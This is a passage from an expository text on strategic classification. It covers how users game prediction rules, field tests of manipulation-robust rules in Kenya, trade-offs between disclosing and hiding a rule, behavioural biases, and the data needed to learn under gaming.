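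Eight weeks of tests followed. The app now offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, say, high earners. It randomly assigned each participant a target trait, an ordinary or robust rule, and a hidden or disclosed version of that rule. Participants with a hidden rule saw only the trait and the maximum reward, while those with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders. Under one disclosed rule, the reward was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every ten calls made. Each rule used at most three features to fit on a small screen.

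Payments in these weeks ranged from 50 to 1,000 shillings, or about $0.50 to $10. Under disclosed rules they averaged between $3 and $4, somewhat less than a typical digital loan in Kenya, which is $4.80.

### What it cost to change phone habits

People responded to the payments. Each extra cent per text raised texts sent by about 25 a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but a joint test across the behaviours rejects the hypothesis that nobody responded.

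The table below gives some of the cost estimates. The last column applies the formula (c/2)d² to a change of ten a week.

| Feature | Cost c (cents) | Cost of ten more a week |
|---|---|---|
| texts sent | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| texts received | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 3 cents |
| calls made | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| different people who sent a text | 6.04 | $3.02 |

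Receiving a call cost more than twice as much as making one, presumably because someone else has to place it. Sending and receiving texts cost about the same. Features that summarise many actions were much harder to change. The estimated cost of changing average call length was over three million cents, which is better read as "no measurable response" than as a price. The cost of changing a feature also had little to do with how well it predicted a trait. Average battery level, for example, was among the best predictors and among the easiest features to change.

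Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation 9% easier than other participants did. Most of the variation in gaming ability was unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) checked the formula against these data. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. The checks gave less support for how they treated links between features. For instance, paying people for missed incoming calls also made them send more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. Most such effects were too noisy to measure, so they set them all to zero.

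### How the robust rule differed

These are the two rules for income, with weights in cents per call or text.

| Feature | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| fixed payment | 301 | 305 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters. It drops texts received and adds evening texts, which are a little harder to change. The weight on calls, which are more than ten times as hard to change as texts, falls by only 13%. The formula implies that a participant of average ability would send 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule and 3 fewer under the robust one.

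When participants could see the rule for income, they sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls than in weeks with a flat payment. Both changes were in the direction the rule rewarded, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Across all the traits, about 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when participants could see the rule, compared with 39% when they could not. People who were told only to look like a high earner mostly guessed wrong about what the rule rewarded.

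### Predicted and measured errors

The researchers scored each rule by comparing what it paid participants with what they should have received. For a yes-or-no trait, the correct payment was 1,000 shillings or nothing. For income, it rose with the amount earned, up to 1,000 shillings. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the correct and actual payments. The table gives errors in dollars for the rules that participants faced. The last two columns combine eight traits, including income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

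| | Income, ordinary | Income, robust | All traits, ordinary | All traits, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicted, if nobody responds | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| predicted, if disclosed | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.81 | 4.03 |
| measured, hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| measured, disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the rules were disclosed, the robust rules' measured error was 11% lower across all traits, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). For income alone, the error was 5% lower, but with only 164 weekly observations the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). When the rules were hidden, the robust ones did about 2% better, which is also inconclusive.

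The appendix contains another pair of predictions for income that are easy to confuse with these results. After the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues re-estimated both rules with corrected costs and a slightly different penalty, but they never tested the new rules on participants. Their model predicts errors under disclosure of $3.88 for the new ordinary rule and $3.59 for the new robust one. If the rules stayed hidden, the errors would be almost equal, at $3.57 and $3.58. The new ordinary rule looks worse than the old one because it puts more weight on texts.

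For all traits together, the model greatly overestimated the error of ordinary rules under disclosure, predicting $7.81 when the measured error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was close, so their predicted advantage was about seven times the real one. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that invite heavy manipulation, and that it may not need precise forecasts of how much manipulation will occur.

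Much of the correction comes from differences in people's ability to game the rules. When the researchers removed the unexplained differences in this ability from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules' errors no better than a model in which nobody responds. Too much variation also made the ranking worse. The researchers had chosen the amount of variation before the tests began, partly to make the robust rules differ noticeably from the ordinary ones. After looking at early results, they kept that amount for all but one week.

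All of these rules were weak predictors even without gaming. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Participants counted as intelligent if they scored above the median on a puzzle test. About half did, so paying everybody $5 would have given an error of about $5.00. The re-estimated ordinary rule for intelligence had a predicted error of $4.97 even if nobody gamed it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the damage gaming does than about the value of phone data.

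### The price of disclosing a rule

The researchers disclosed some rules and hid others at random, so they could measure how much disclosure increases a platform's error. For ordinary rules, disclosure raised the error from $3.78 to $4.64, or by 23%. If a platform disclosed its rule and also switched to a robust one, its error would rise to $4.13, or by 9.3%. Switching thus removes 59% of the increase from disclosure, with a standard error of 19 percentage points.

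*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier version, reports lower losses of 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust ones. Its main results averaged only the income and intelligence challenges and left out some weeks, while the later text combines all eight traits. The 6% was also the loss from disclosing a rule that was already robust, whereas the 9.3% is measured from a hidden ordinary rule. On the older definition, the new data give a rise from $3.71 to $4.13, or 11%. Both losses are therefore larger in the newer results, and the robust rules still lose about half as much as the ordinary ones.

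A platform could estimate this loss before it discloses anything. Using only the cost estimates, the model predicted that a robust rule would lose 9.8% under disclosure, and the researchers then measured a loss of 9.3%.

### Departures from the plan

The most important change from the researchers' pre-registered plan was in how they chose which traits to test. The plan called for traits that were easy to explain and that phone use could predict reasonably well. They later also required that a trait raise no ethical concerns and that the ordinary and robust rules for it differ enough. They acknowledge that the last criterion favours traits for which manipulation does more harm. Three of the eight traits were themselves measures of phone use in a participant's first week, such as the number of texts sent. The 11% gain and the 23% loss from disclosure are therefore probably larger than they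 would be for randomly chosen traits.

Other changes seem less important. A larger budget paid for more participants, four more weeks of tests and a rise in the top reward from 250 to 1,000 shillings. The researchers dropped one week because a server failed to record data, and one trait because of a coding error in participants' ages. They also found two mistakes in their calculations, one in the cost estimates and one in the spread of gaming ability. Under their final model, the typical robust rule in the field still achieved 90% of the improvement that a fully corrected rule would have.

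Practice may also have affected the result, since the app had earlier paid many participants to change the same behaviours that the final rules used. Excluding those participants hardly changed the result. The errors were $4.68 for disclosed ordinary rules and $4.11 for robust ones.

### From phone challenges to real loans

The test differs from a real lending decision in ways that could matter. Participants earned a little more for every extra call, whereas a loan applicant gains a great deal, but only by crossing a threshold. Participants could earn at most about $10 a week, and each challenge ended after six days, which left little time for them to learn from one another or for anyone to sell advice. With more at stake, people would probably game harder, which would make a robust rule more useful but also take the platform further from the range in which it had measured the costs of gaming.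 The rules were also linear and had three features, so the results provide little evidence about the large non-linear models that many platforms use.

The method also takes a lot of time and data to set up. Measuring users' costs of changing their behaviour took 19 weeks and close to 8,000 weekly observations of people whom the app paid to change a single behaviour. When Björkegren and colleagues repeated the estimation using one randomly chosen paid week per person, and averaged over many such draws, they got nearly the same costs, so the method could suit a lender that sees each applicant once. They also worked out a version for platforms whose users are already gaming a rule. The platform would randomly vary the rule's weights between users, measure the responses, and subtract them to recover natural behaviour. This addresses the double counting that comes from training on gamed records,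 but they have not tried it in the field.

### Cheaper ways to prepare for gaming

Björkegren and colleagues used their estimated costs to simulate some alternatives. The simplest leaves out the features that are easiest to change. They also tried replacing the experiment with a survey. The table gives the model's predicted errors under disclosure, in dollars.

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
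| ordinary | 3.876 | 4.988 |
| ordinary, without the cheaper half of features | 3.602 | 4.991 |
| robust, with costs from the survey | 3.644 | 4.989 |
| robust, with costs from the experiment | 3.591 | 4.975 |

For income, leaving out the half of the features that are easier to manipulate achieves almost all of the robust rule's predicted gain, but for intelligence it does slightly worse than making no adjustment, because it discards useful information. A platform using this approach still has to know which features are easier to manipulate, and here that knowledge came from the experiment. Repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse, and for intelligence it ended up performing worse than the original rule.

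In the survey, 158 online workers and 13 experts guessed how Kenyans would respond to payments. In one question, they read that a typical person sends 55 texts a week and guessed how many that person would send if paid two cents for each. Accurate guesses earned a bonus. The researchers had planned to ask participants in Nairobi as well, but the survey started too late.

The guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents greatly underestimated the differences between behaviours. Among seven features that the income and intelligence rules used, the highest measured cost was about a hundred times the lowest, but the highest guess was only about one and a half times the lowest. A rule trained on these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's predicted gain for income, largely because respondents gave sending texts a lower cost than making calls. It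 achieved none of the predicted gain for intelligence. These figures all come from the same model that overstated the harm to ordinary rules, and nobody has yet tried a survey-based rule on real users.

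## When the platform does not know how users will respond

Strategy-robust training relies on predicting what users will do, and the prediction may be wrong. The platform may misjudge how difficult or expensive it is for users to change their features. Users may not know the platform's rule, or may know it and still respond badly.

### Small errors in the assumed cost

Björkegren and colleagues could spend 19 weeks measuring costs before they tested their rules in Kenya. A bank whose regulator has to approve each new rule can't experiment like that, and in some settings even one bad round does too much harm. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore study a platform that has to commit to a single rule before it sees how users respond.

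In the worked example, a wrong guess lowers accuracy only slightly. The lender publishes a threshold of 0.7 because it thinks raising a score costs 5 per unit, which would let applicants add at most 0.2. If the real cost is 2.5, they can add 0.4, everyone who started above 0.3 is approved, and accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.71. The loss is small because many applicants near the cut-off are about as likely to repay as to default, so the lender's decisions about them were never very accurate.

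Suppose that everyone who would default starts at 0.49 and everyone who would repay starts at 0.51. At a cost of 5 per unit, a threshold of 0.7 separates the two groups perfectly, because good borrowers need to add only 0.19, while the 0.21 that bad borrowers need costs too much. But if the real cost is 4.7, everyone can reach 0.7, and if it is 5.3, no one can. If one applicant in ten would repay, accuracy falls from 100% to 10% at the lower cost, where the lender approves everyone, and to 90% at the higher cost, where it makes no loans.

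Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that this can happen with linear rules however close the assumed cost is to the real one. For any two different costs, they construct a population that the platform could classify perfectly under either cost if it knew which one applied. Any rule that is perfect under the first cost misclassifies a share ε of people under the second, and any rule that is perfect under the second misclassifies 1 − ε under the first, where ε can be anything up to one half. The result rules out any guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data, but because the population is constructed to produce these errors, it doesn't show how much a typical platform would lose.

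They also worked out the loss for a more ordinary population, in which qualified and unqualified users are equally common and each group's features follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ in every direction. Let d be the distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between them, and e the error in the platform's estimate of how far users can move towards acceptance. The wrong cost then adds

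Φ(d/σ) − ½[Φ((d − e)/σ) + Φ((d + e)/σ)]

to the error rate, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If d is 2σ, a platform that knows the cost is right 97.7% of the time. Accuracy falls to 96.3% when e is half of σ, to 92.0% when e equals σ, and to 75.0% when e is 2σ.

Errors in estimating the cost of changing a feature do the most harm when that cost is low, because the distance a user can move is the benefit divided by the cost. Suppose the benefit is 1. If the cost is 5 per unit and the platform assumes 5.05, it expects users to move 0.198 units when they can move 0.2. If the cost is 0.05 and the platform assumes 0.10, the error is again 0.05, but the platform expects users to move 10 units when they can move 20.

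### Training for the worst plausible cost

A cautious platform that assumes gaming is very easy may set a rule so strict that it shuts out qualified users, who also have to change their features to meet it. Suppose the lender knows only that raising a score costs between 2.5 and 5 per unit, so applicants can add between 0.2 and 0.4.

| Published threshold | Accuracy if applicants can add 0.2 | if 0.3 | if 0.4 | Worst case |
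|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The most cautious threshold, 0.9, has the same worst case as the least cautious one. The lender can guarantee the most by publishing 0.8.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld turn this into a training method. The platform specifies a set C of costs that it considers plausible and looks for the rule with the lowest loss under the worst of them. The loss is a version of the strategic hinge loss. When features have different prices, the r‖w‖ in that loss becomes r‖w‖_c, where r is the most a user will spend. For a cost based on ordinary distance, with sⱼ as the price of feature j,

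‖w‖_c = √[(w₁/s₁)² + (w₂/s₂)² + …],

so a weight on a cheap feature counts for more. The platform then solves

minimise over w, b: max over c in C: average of max{0, 1 − y(w · x + b + r‖w‖_c)} + λr‖w‖_c.

The algorithm takes these steps:

1. Set a lowest and a highest plausible price for each feature.
2. For the current weights, find the cost in this set that makes the loss largest. Prices affect the loss only through the single number ‖w‖_c, so the algorithm can search along a line and does not have to try every combination of prices.
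3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss under that cost.
4. Repeat, finding the worst cost afresh each time.

The strategic hinge loss is not convex, so the third step can get stuck in a local minimum. The last term of the objective is a penalty that prevents this. If λ is at least the share of qualified users, the penalty makes the problem convex for every cost at once.

The guarantee bounds the rule's error rate under the worst cost in the set. With high probability, this error rate exceeds the lowest worst-case hinge loss that any rule could achieve by at most the sum of two terms. One term shrinks with the square root of the number of training rounds, and the other with the square root of the number of examples. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because the hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate and may be much larger.

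The guarantee applies only if users' real cost is in the set of costs the platform considers. If the set is very wide, the platform gives up accuracy to protect itself against costs that users never face. The guarantee still holds if costs change after the platform publishes its rule, as long as the new costs are in the set. A platform that chose its set before language models made text easy to alter would probably have made it too narrow. The work is entirely theoretical, so it offers no evidence on how wide a set real platforms would need.

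### The price of keeping a rule secret

So far, we have assumed that users know the rule exactly. When a secret rule leaks, though, they may get only a rough idea of it. In Germany, for example, campaigners asked people to donate their credit data to help reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to a strategy-robust rule when users have to learn it from other people's results.

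In their model, the platform trains a rule f on the assumption that users will respond to f. It then keeps f secret. Users see the features of m other people and the decisions they received, fit their own estimate f̂, and respond to that. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where the first term is the platform's error rate when users respond to f̂ and the second is its error rate when they respond to f. If the price is positive, the platform would do better to publish the rule.

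Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 0.7 secret and applicants estimate it at 0.68. Those who started between 0.5 and 0.68 raise their scores to 0.68 and stop. Those between 0.68 and 0.7 think they already qualify and do nothing. The lender therefore accepts only people who started above 0.7, and its accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.71. If applicants had instead guessed 0.72, nearly everyone who should be accepted would have been, and accuracy would have stayed at 0.75. Guessing slightly too low is much worse than guessing slightly too high, because raising a score takes effort and users stop as soon as they think they have done enough.

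The applicants' estimate was wrong about only 2% of scores, but it changed the decision for 20% of applicants. Ghalme and colleagues call this 20% the enlargement set. They proved that everyone in it would be accepted if the platform published the rule and is rejected when it doesn't. Secrecy therefore adds a mistake for each qualified person in the set and removes one for each unqualified person. Secrecy can't remove more mistakes than the published rule would have made, so the price of opacity must be positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error rate. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The lender's error rate is 25% and its enlargement set is 20%, yet the price is positive because 60% of the people in the set would repay.

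Secrecy can also improve accuracy. Suppose the lender had ignored gaming and used a threshold of 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 0.71 when applicants know it. If it kept the threshold secret and applicants guessed 0.48, those who aimed for 0.48 would fall short, and accuracy would be 0.75. Secrecy helps this lender because most of the people it keeps out would default, but it hurts a lender that has already raised its threshold and needs good borrowers to reach it.

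Ghalme and colleagues measured the price of opacity in simulations, using Hardt and colleagues' algorithm for the platform. In the first simulation, scores followed a normal distribution, everyone above the average was qualified, and users could move up to two standard deviations. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when users saw only a few examples. It levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around a hundred, even though their estimates of the platform's rule were almost exactly right by then. This population is close to the worst case, because nearly half of it is qualified but has to move to be accepted.

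The second simulation used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending service. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as their card use and number of credit inquiries. When they knew the rule, the robust algorithm was about as accurate as an ordinary model on ungamed data (84%). Keeping the rule secret lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples and by about 4 points when they had 4,096. With 1,024 examples, most applicants changed their features in the right direction, but many stopped short of the decision boundary.

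Secrecy also hurt people with few contacts. When applicants had seen very few examples, the service rejected about half of the qualified ones it would have accepted had the rule been published. Prosper's records include a social network, so the researchers could simulate what applicants would learn from their contacts and their contacts' contacts. In the simulation, one woman would have got her loan if she had changed nothing. But the service had refused almost everyone she knew, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features to suit what she thought it was, and lost the loan.

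The platform could avoid the price of opacity if it knew what users believed about its rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the platform can predict f̂ for every rule it might choose, it can learn a good rule from data much as it would in the standard model. But hiding the rule from users makes their behaviour harder for the platform to predict.

### Telling users part of the rule

A platform can publish partial information about its rule. Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* that users share a prior belief about which rule is in force. The platform fixes its rule, then announces a set of rules that includes it. Users update their beliefs and make whatever change has the highest expected benefit.

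The lender example illustrates why a partial announcement might be best. Suppose the lender's threshold is fixed at 0.6, but applicants believe there is an 80% chance that it is 0.4, a 10% chance that it is 0.6 and a 10% chance that it is 0.8.

| What the lender announces | Who gets in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | those who started above 0.58 | 0.744 |
| "the threshold is not 0.4" | those who started above 0.50 | 0.750 |
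| "the threshold is 0.6" | those who started above 0.40 | 0.740 |

If the lender announces nothing, applicants think reaching 0.6 adds only 10 percentage points to their chances. That is worth 0.1 to them, so they will raise their scores by no more than 0.02. Once the lender rules out 0.4, reaching 0.6 gives them an even chance, and they will raise their scores by up to 0.1. If they know the threshold, they will raise them by up to 0.2, and too many bad borrowers get loans.

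The partial announcement helps here only because the lender can't change its threshold. If it could, it would publish a threshold of 0.7 and also get an accuracy of 0.75. Partial announcement also requires the lender to know what applicants believe.

### Deliberately ambiguous rules

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld let the platform jointly choose the rule it will apply and the set of possible rules it announces. Users assign no probabilities to the rules in the set and prepare for the worst case, so they change their features only if a change worth the effort would get them accepted under every rule in the set. The platform then applies the rule it chose in private.

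They give the example of a firm that announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without revealing which. To add some numbers, suppose the pass mark is 70, the job is worth 1 to a candidate, and each extra point in either subject takes effort equivalent to 0.1. The firm has decided to test problem-solving. A strong candidate has 66 in both subjects, and a weak one has 66 in problem-solving and 30 in algorithms. If the firm announced its choice, both would add four points and pass, and no other pass mark would separate them. If the firm doesn't reveal its choice, the strong candidate adds four points in each subject, for a total effort of 0.8, and passes. The weak candidate would need 44 extra points to be sure of passing, so gives up and fails with 66.

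Adding a rule to the set can only shrink the range of positions that all the rules accept, so it discourages more people from moving. This improves accuracy if the people it discourages are mostly unqualified and reduces accuracy if they are mostly qualified.

If only the threshold is ambiguous, the platform gains nothing it couldn't get from a published rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that this ambiguity has the same effect as a higher cost of manipulation. It may suppress more gaming, but it can't raise the best attainable accuracy. A lender that announces only that its threshold is between 0.6 and 0.7, and applies 0.6, accepts the same people as one that publishes 0.7.

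Ambiguity about the weights can also let the platform separate groups that no single straight boundary could. With a published linear rule, the best accuracy after gaming equals the best accuracy of any linear rule without gaming. But when users have to satisfy several linear rules at once, the line between those who try and those who give up can bend. On one synthetic dataset, a model that did not account for gaming was 62.9% accurate once users responded, while one that accounted for gaming and used a single disclosed rule was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy was 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. Hikri and Rosenfeld assigned the labels in this dataset using three straight lines, which suits the method unusually well.

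They also tested it on American survey data, predicting whether people in Alabama had a job while simulated users responded to a range of possible weights. Accuracy rose as the range widened, then levelled off before the widest setting. When ambiguity was added to a model trained for full disclosure, its accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than guessing. A platform that wants to be vague therefore has to plan for it during training.

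Without limits on the set of rules it announces, a platform could hide its real rule completely by announcing it together with the exact opposite rule, since nobody could satisfy both. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that a regulator cap the number of rules in the set or how much they may differ. In one of their simulations, a moderate amount of ambiguity reduced the average cost for qualified users to be certain of acceptance, but more ambiguity raised it again.

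The model's weak point is its assumption that users are very cautious. In the interview example, a weak candidate who thought the two subjects equally likely to be tested could spend 0.4 on problem-solving for an even chance of a job worth 1. That chance is worth 0.5 on average, more than the candidate spends, and the candidate would pass because the firm does test problem-solving.

### Disclosure or secrecy

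According to the theory, a platform has selfish reasons to publish its rule, besides any duty to explain its decisions. Publication makes users' responses easier to predict, and it lets qualified people reach a threshold that the platform has raised on purpose. It also keeps users from making useless changes.

In the Kenya field test, by contrast, the robust rules made smaller errors when hidden than when disclosed, so the price of opacity was negative. One likely reason is that participants had no threshold to meet, so a slightly wrong idea of the rule couldn't waste all their effort. Differences in gaming ability, which a platform can't fully correct for, may also have increased the errors under disclosure.

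Secrecy therefore looks most attractive when gaming mainly helps unqualified users and outsiders can learn little about the rule. It looks worst when the platform makes yes-or-no decisions with a raised threshold that many qualified users have to reach. A lender of the kind in the worked example is in the second position, but one that had never adjusted its threshold would have good reason to fear publication. (Keeping a fairness constraint secret raises separate issues, which a later section covers.)

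### Users who misjudge a published rule

Even with full disclosure, users may not choose their best response. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, trace the assumption that they will to mainstream economics, which long modelled people as perfectly informed and always choosing the best option. Behavioural economists have challenged this model for decades.

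Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study users who see the weights of a linear rule but misjudge how much each one matters. The weights add up to 1, and users distort them much as people distort probabilities. One common formula for this, from the economist Drazen Prelec, turns the largest weight z into

p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ).

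A γ of 1 means no distortion, and lower values mean more distortion. With two features and a γ of 0.64, a weight of 0.7 feels like 0.60, so the other feature's weight of 0.3 feels like 0.40.

Users with this bias put effort into the wrong features. Some stop short of the real boundary, some go further than they need to, and some do nothing because they wrongly believe that they will be accepted anyway or that they have no chance. The platform gains from the bias if most of the people who miss out because of it are unqualified, but loses if most are qualified. Ebrahimi and colleagues give an example in which the platform does worse than it would with perfectly rational users even though it knows about the bias and chooses the best rule for it.

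They then tested for this bias in 100 Americans recruited online. Each participant had to advise a family member on how to divide ten hours between parts of a college application, such as the résumé and cover letter. A bar chart showed the true weight that an AI system gave each part. The first four hours on any part added 5 points each to its score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. The researchers varied the number of parts and whether their weights were similar.

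| Features and weights | Best answer | All ten hours on one feature | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| two, similar | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| four, similar | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| two, unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| four, unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found the best plan, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. With two unequal features, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but participants spent an average of about two hours too few on the résumé. With four unequal features, they spent about four hours too few on the most important one, and 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important one, where any time was wasted.

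These results are consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. The value of an extra hour halves after the fourth, so to see that the résumé deserved eight hours, participants had to notice that its weight was more than twice the cover letter's. Some may have got the arithmetic wrong or preferred not to leave anything out. Misjudging the weights would not explain why, when the weights were similar, the participants who went wrong all spent too much time on the résumé, which had the lower starting score. The advice was also hypothetical, and each group had only about 25 people. The study shows that people often fail to find the best response even when given a truthful explanation, but it did not measure how their mistakes would affect a platform's accuracy.

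### Training for biased users

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, simulated that effect. They took three biases from prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of how people choose under risk. Their users

- count losses, including the cost of changing their features, 2.25 times as heavily as gains;
- judge their current chances only roughly, by rounding them to one of a few levels;
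- overrate small chances and underrate large ones, so that a 5% chance feels like about 11% and an 80% chance like about 68%.

If p is the user's chance of acceptance after a move and r is their rounded estimate of where they stand, the user chooses the move that maximises

w(p)(1 − r)^α − κ · w(1 − p) · r^β − κλ · c(x, x')^β.

Here w distorts probabilities, κ is the extra weight on losses, and λ is the weight on costs. The powers α and β, both below 1, make users less sensitive to each further unit of gain or loss. The first term represents the hope of acceptance, the second the fear of rejection, and the third the dislike of bearing the cost.

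A platform that trains for rational users can over-defend or under-defend. It over-defends when it raises its threshold against gaming that never happens. If all the lender's applicants gave up on gaming, its threshold of 0.7 would lower accuracy to 0.71. It under-defends when users manipulate more than it expected. With a single threshold, the damage has to come from users who spend more on gaming than acceptance is worth to them. Lv and colleagues describe the extra manipulation as users overshooting the boundary, but overshooting a single threshold makes no difference, because those users would have been accepted anyway.

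The table gives accuracy in per cent for linear models trained on each assumption, with simulated users of both kinds.

| Dataset | Trained for rational users, faces rational | Trained for rational users, faces biased | Trained for biased users, faces biased | Trained for biased users, faces rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 78.5 | 72.4 | 81.5 | 75.3 |
| Credit | 76.1 | 69.5 | 82.4 | 77.0 |
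| Diabetes | 70.3 | 64.7 | 74.5 | 71.2 |
| German (credit) | 74.3 | 68.2 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Spam | 83.9 | 78.4 | 89.3 | 82.9 |
| Synthetic | 81.6 | 73.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |

Models trained for rational users lost 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points when users were biased, and still lost 3.4 to 6.5 points when one user in five was rational and the rest were biased. Models trained for biased users did far better with biased users and lost at most about three points with rational ones.

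The gains in the third column are best read as an upper limit, because training assumed the same kinds of bias that the simulated users had. On three datasets, the model trained for biased users beat the model trained for rational users even when users were rational, but only by about one point, which is roughly the variation between runs.

A platform can estimate the strength of each bias from records of people's features before and after they manipulated them, but one that has to get its first rule right has no such records. It could instead ask language models how applicants would respond. Xie, Rauch and Zhang, in *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), compared such answers with the responses that theory predicts. They also point out that real applicants increasingly ask language models for advice before responding to a decision rule. An applicant with a chatbot could easily solve the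 ten-hour puzzle that most of Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants got wrong, so the assumption of a best response may become more accurate as people leave the calculation to chatbots.

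## Limits set by the type of model and the amount of data

Even if every user responded optimally and the platform could predict each response perfectly, the platform would still have to choose its rule from some family, such as linear models or neural networks, and learn it from a limited number of past cases. Users' responses affect how much data a family needs and how well its rules can perform.

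### Why fitting the data can fail

The usual method in machine learning, empirical risk minimisation, is to pick the rule from a given family that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Given enough data, that rule will be nearly as accurate on new cases as the best rule in the family. Zhang and Conitzer (2021) show in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* that this guarantee fails when people can change their features.

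One example has three positions, A, B and C. Half of users start at A and are unqualified, and the other half start at B and are qualified. Users at A can move to B, and users at B can move to C, but nobody can get from A to C. A platform that fits the data rejects users at A and accepts users at B, which classifies every past case correctly. Users at A then move to B, so the platform accepts everyone and is wrong about half of them, however much data it had.

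A rule that accepts only C would never be wrong, because users at B can move to C and users at A can't. But on the original data this rule rejects everyone and looks no more accurate than a coin toss. To find this rule, the platform has to count each rule's mistakes after users have moved, as the strategy-robust methods described earlier do. Zhang and Conitzer proved that this approach needs about as few examples as any method could.

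### How much data a platform needs

A more flexible family of rules needs more data. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of users for whom the family can produce every possible combination of acceptances and rejections. For thresholds on a single score, it is 1, because no threshold can accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. For linear rules with d features, it is d + 1.

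When users respond, what matters is the combinations that the family can produce after they have moved. Call this version of the measure D. To come within ε of the best rule's accuracy with probability 1 − δ, the platform needs a number of examples proportional to

(D + log(1/δ))/ε².

Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data as long as the other quantities stay the same.

Users' responses can make a family of models much simpler. Suppose a non-profit lender selects customers by their savings, and customers can hide savings but can't invent them. If the lender considers every possible rule, the ordinary VC dimension is infinite and no amount of data is enough. But anyone with more than the smallest accepted amount can qualify by hiding the excess, so every rule works like a threshold and D is 1.

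Users' responses can also make a family of rules more complex. If each rule accepts only one position, the ordinary VC dimension is 1. Suppose there are ten users and 1,024 other positions, and a different subset of the users can reach each position. The platform can then choose exactly which users are accepted by choosing which position to accept, so D is 10.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) works out D when users also differ in what they want. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people wanted a test, while others avoided one because they feared losing income. If costs are separable, as in Hardt and colleagues, and nobody is indifferent to the decision, D is at most 2 for any family. If a given change costs everyone the same, D for linear rules is at most d + 1, the same as without gaming.

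If costs differ from person to person, D can be infinite even for linear rules with two features. The proof relies on unlimited variety in costs, because it gives every user a differently shaped set of feasible moves. If users fall into k groups with the same costs within each group, the d + 1 limit applies to each group separately, so D can't exceed k(d + 1).

Differences in what users want make a linear rule harder to compute. Even when some linear rule would classify everyone in the training data correctly after they change their features, finding it is NP-hard in general. Sundaram and colleagues found a fast method that works when a given change in features is equally hard for everyone and every unqualified user wants acceptance at least as much as any qualified user does. The standard model meets that condition.

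A platform short of data could also limit itself to rules that nobody has a reason to game. Zhang and Conitzer proved that the VC dimension of such rules is at most the size of the largest set of positions in which none can reach another, even in several moves. This holds whatever family of rules the platform starts with. In the example with A, B and C, the limit is 1.

But the restriction can greatly reduce accuracy. Users at A can pose as users at B, so a rule that nobody games can accept B only if it also accepts A, and it will misclassify half of users. The restriction doesn't reduce accuracy if anyone who can go from A to B and from B to C can also go straight from A to C. Hiding savings meets this condition, but moves on a fixed budget don't, because an applicant who can add 0.2 to a score can't necessarily add 0.4.

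### What happens to a curved boundary

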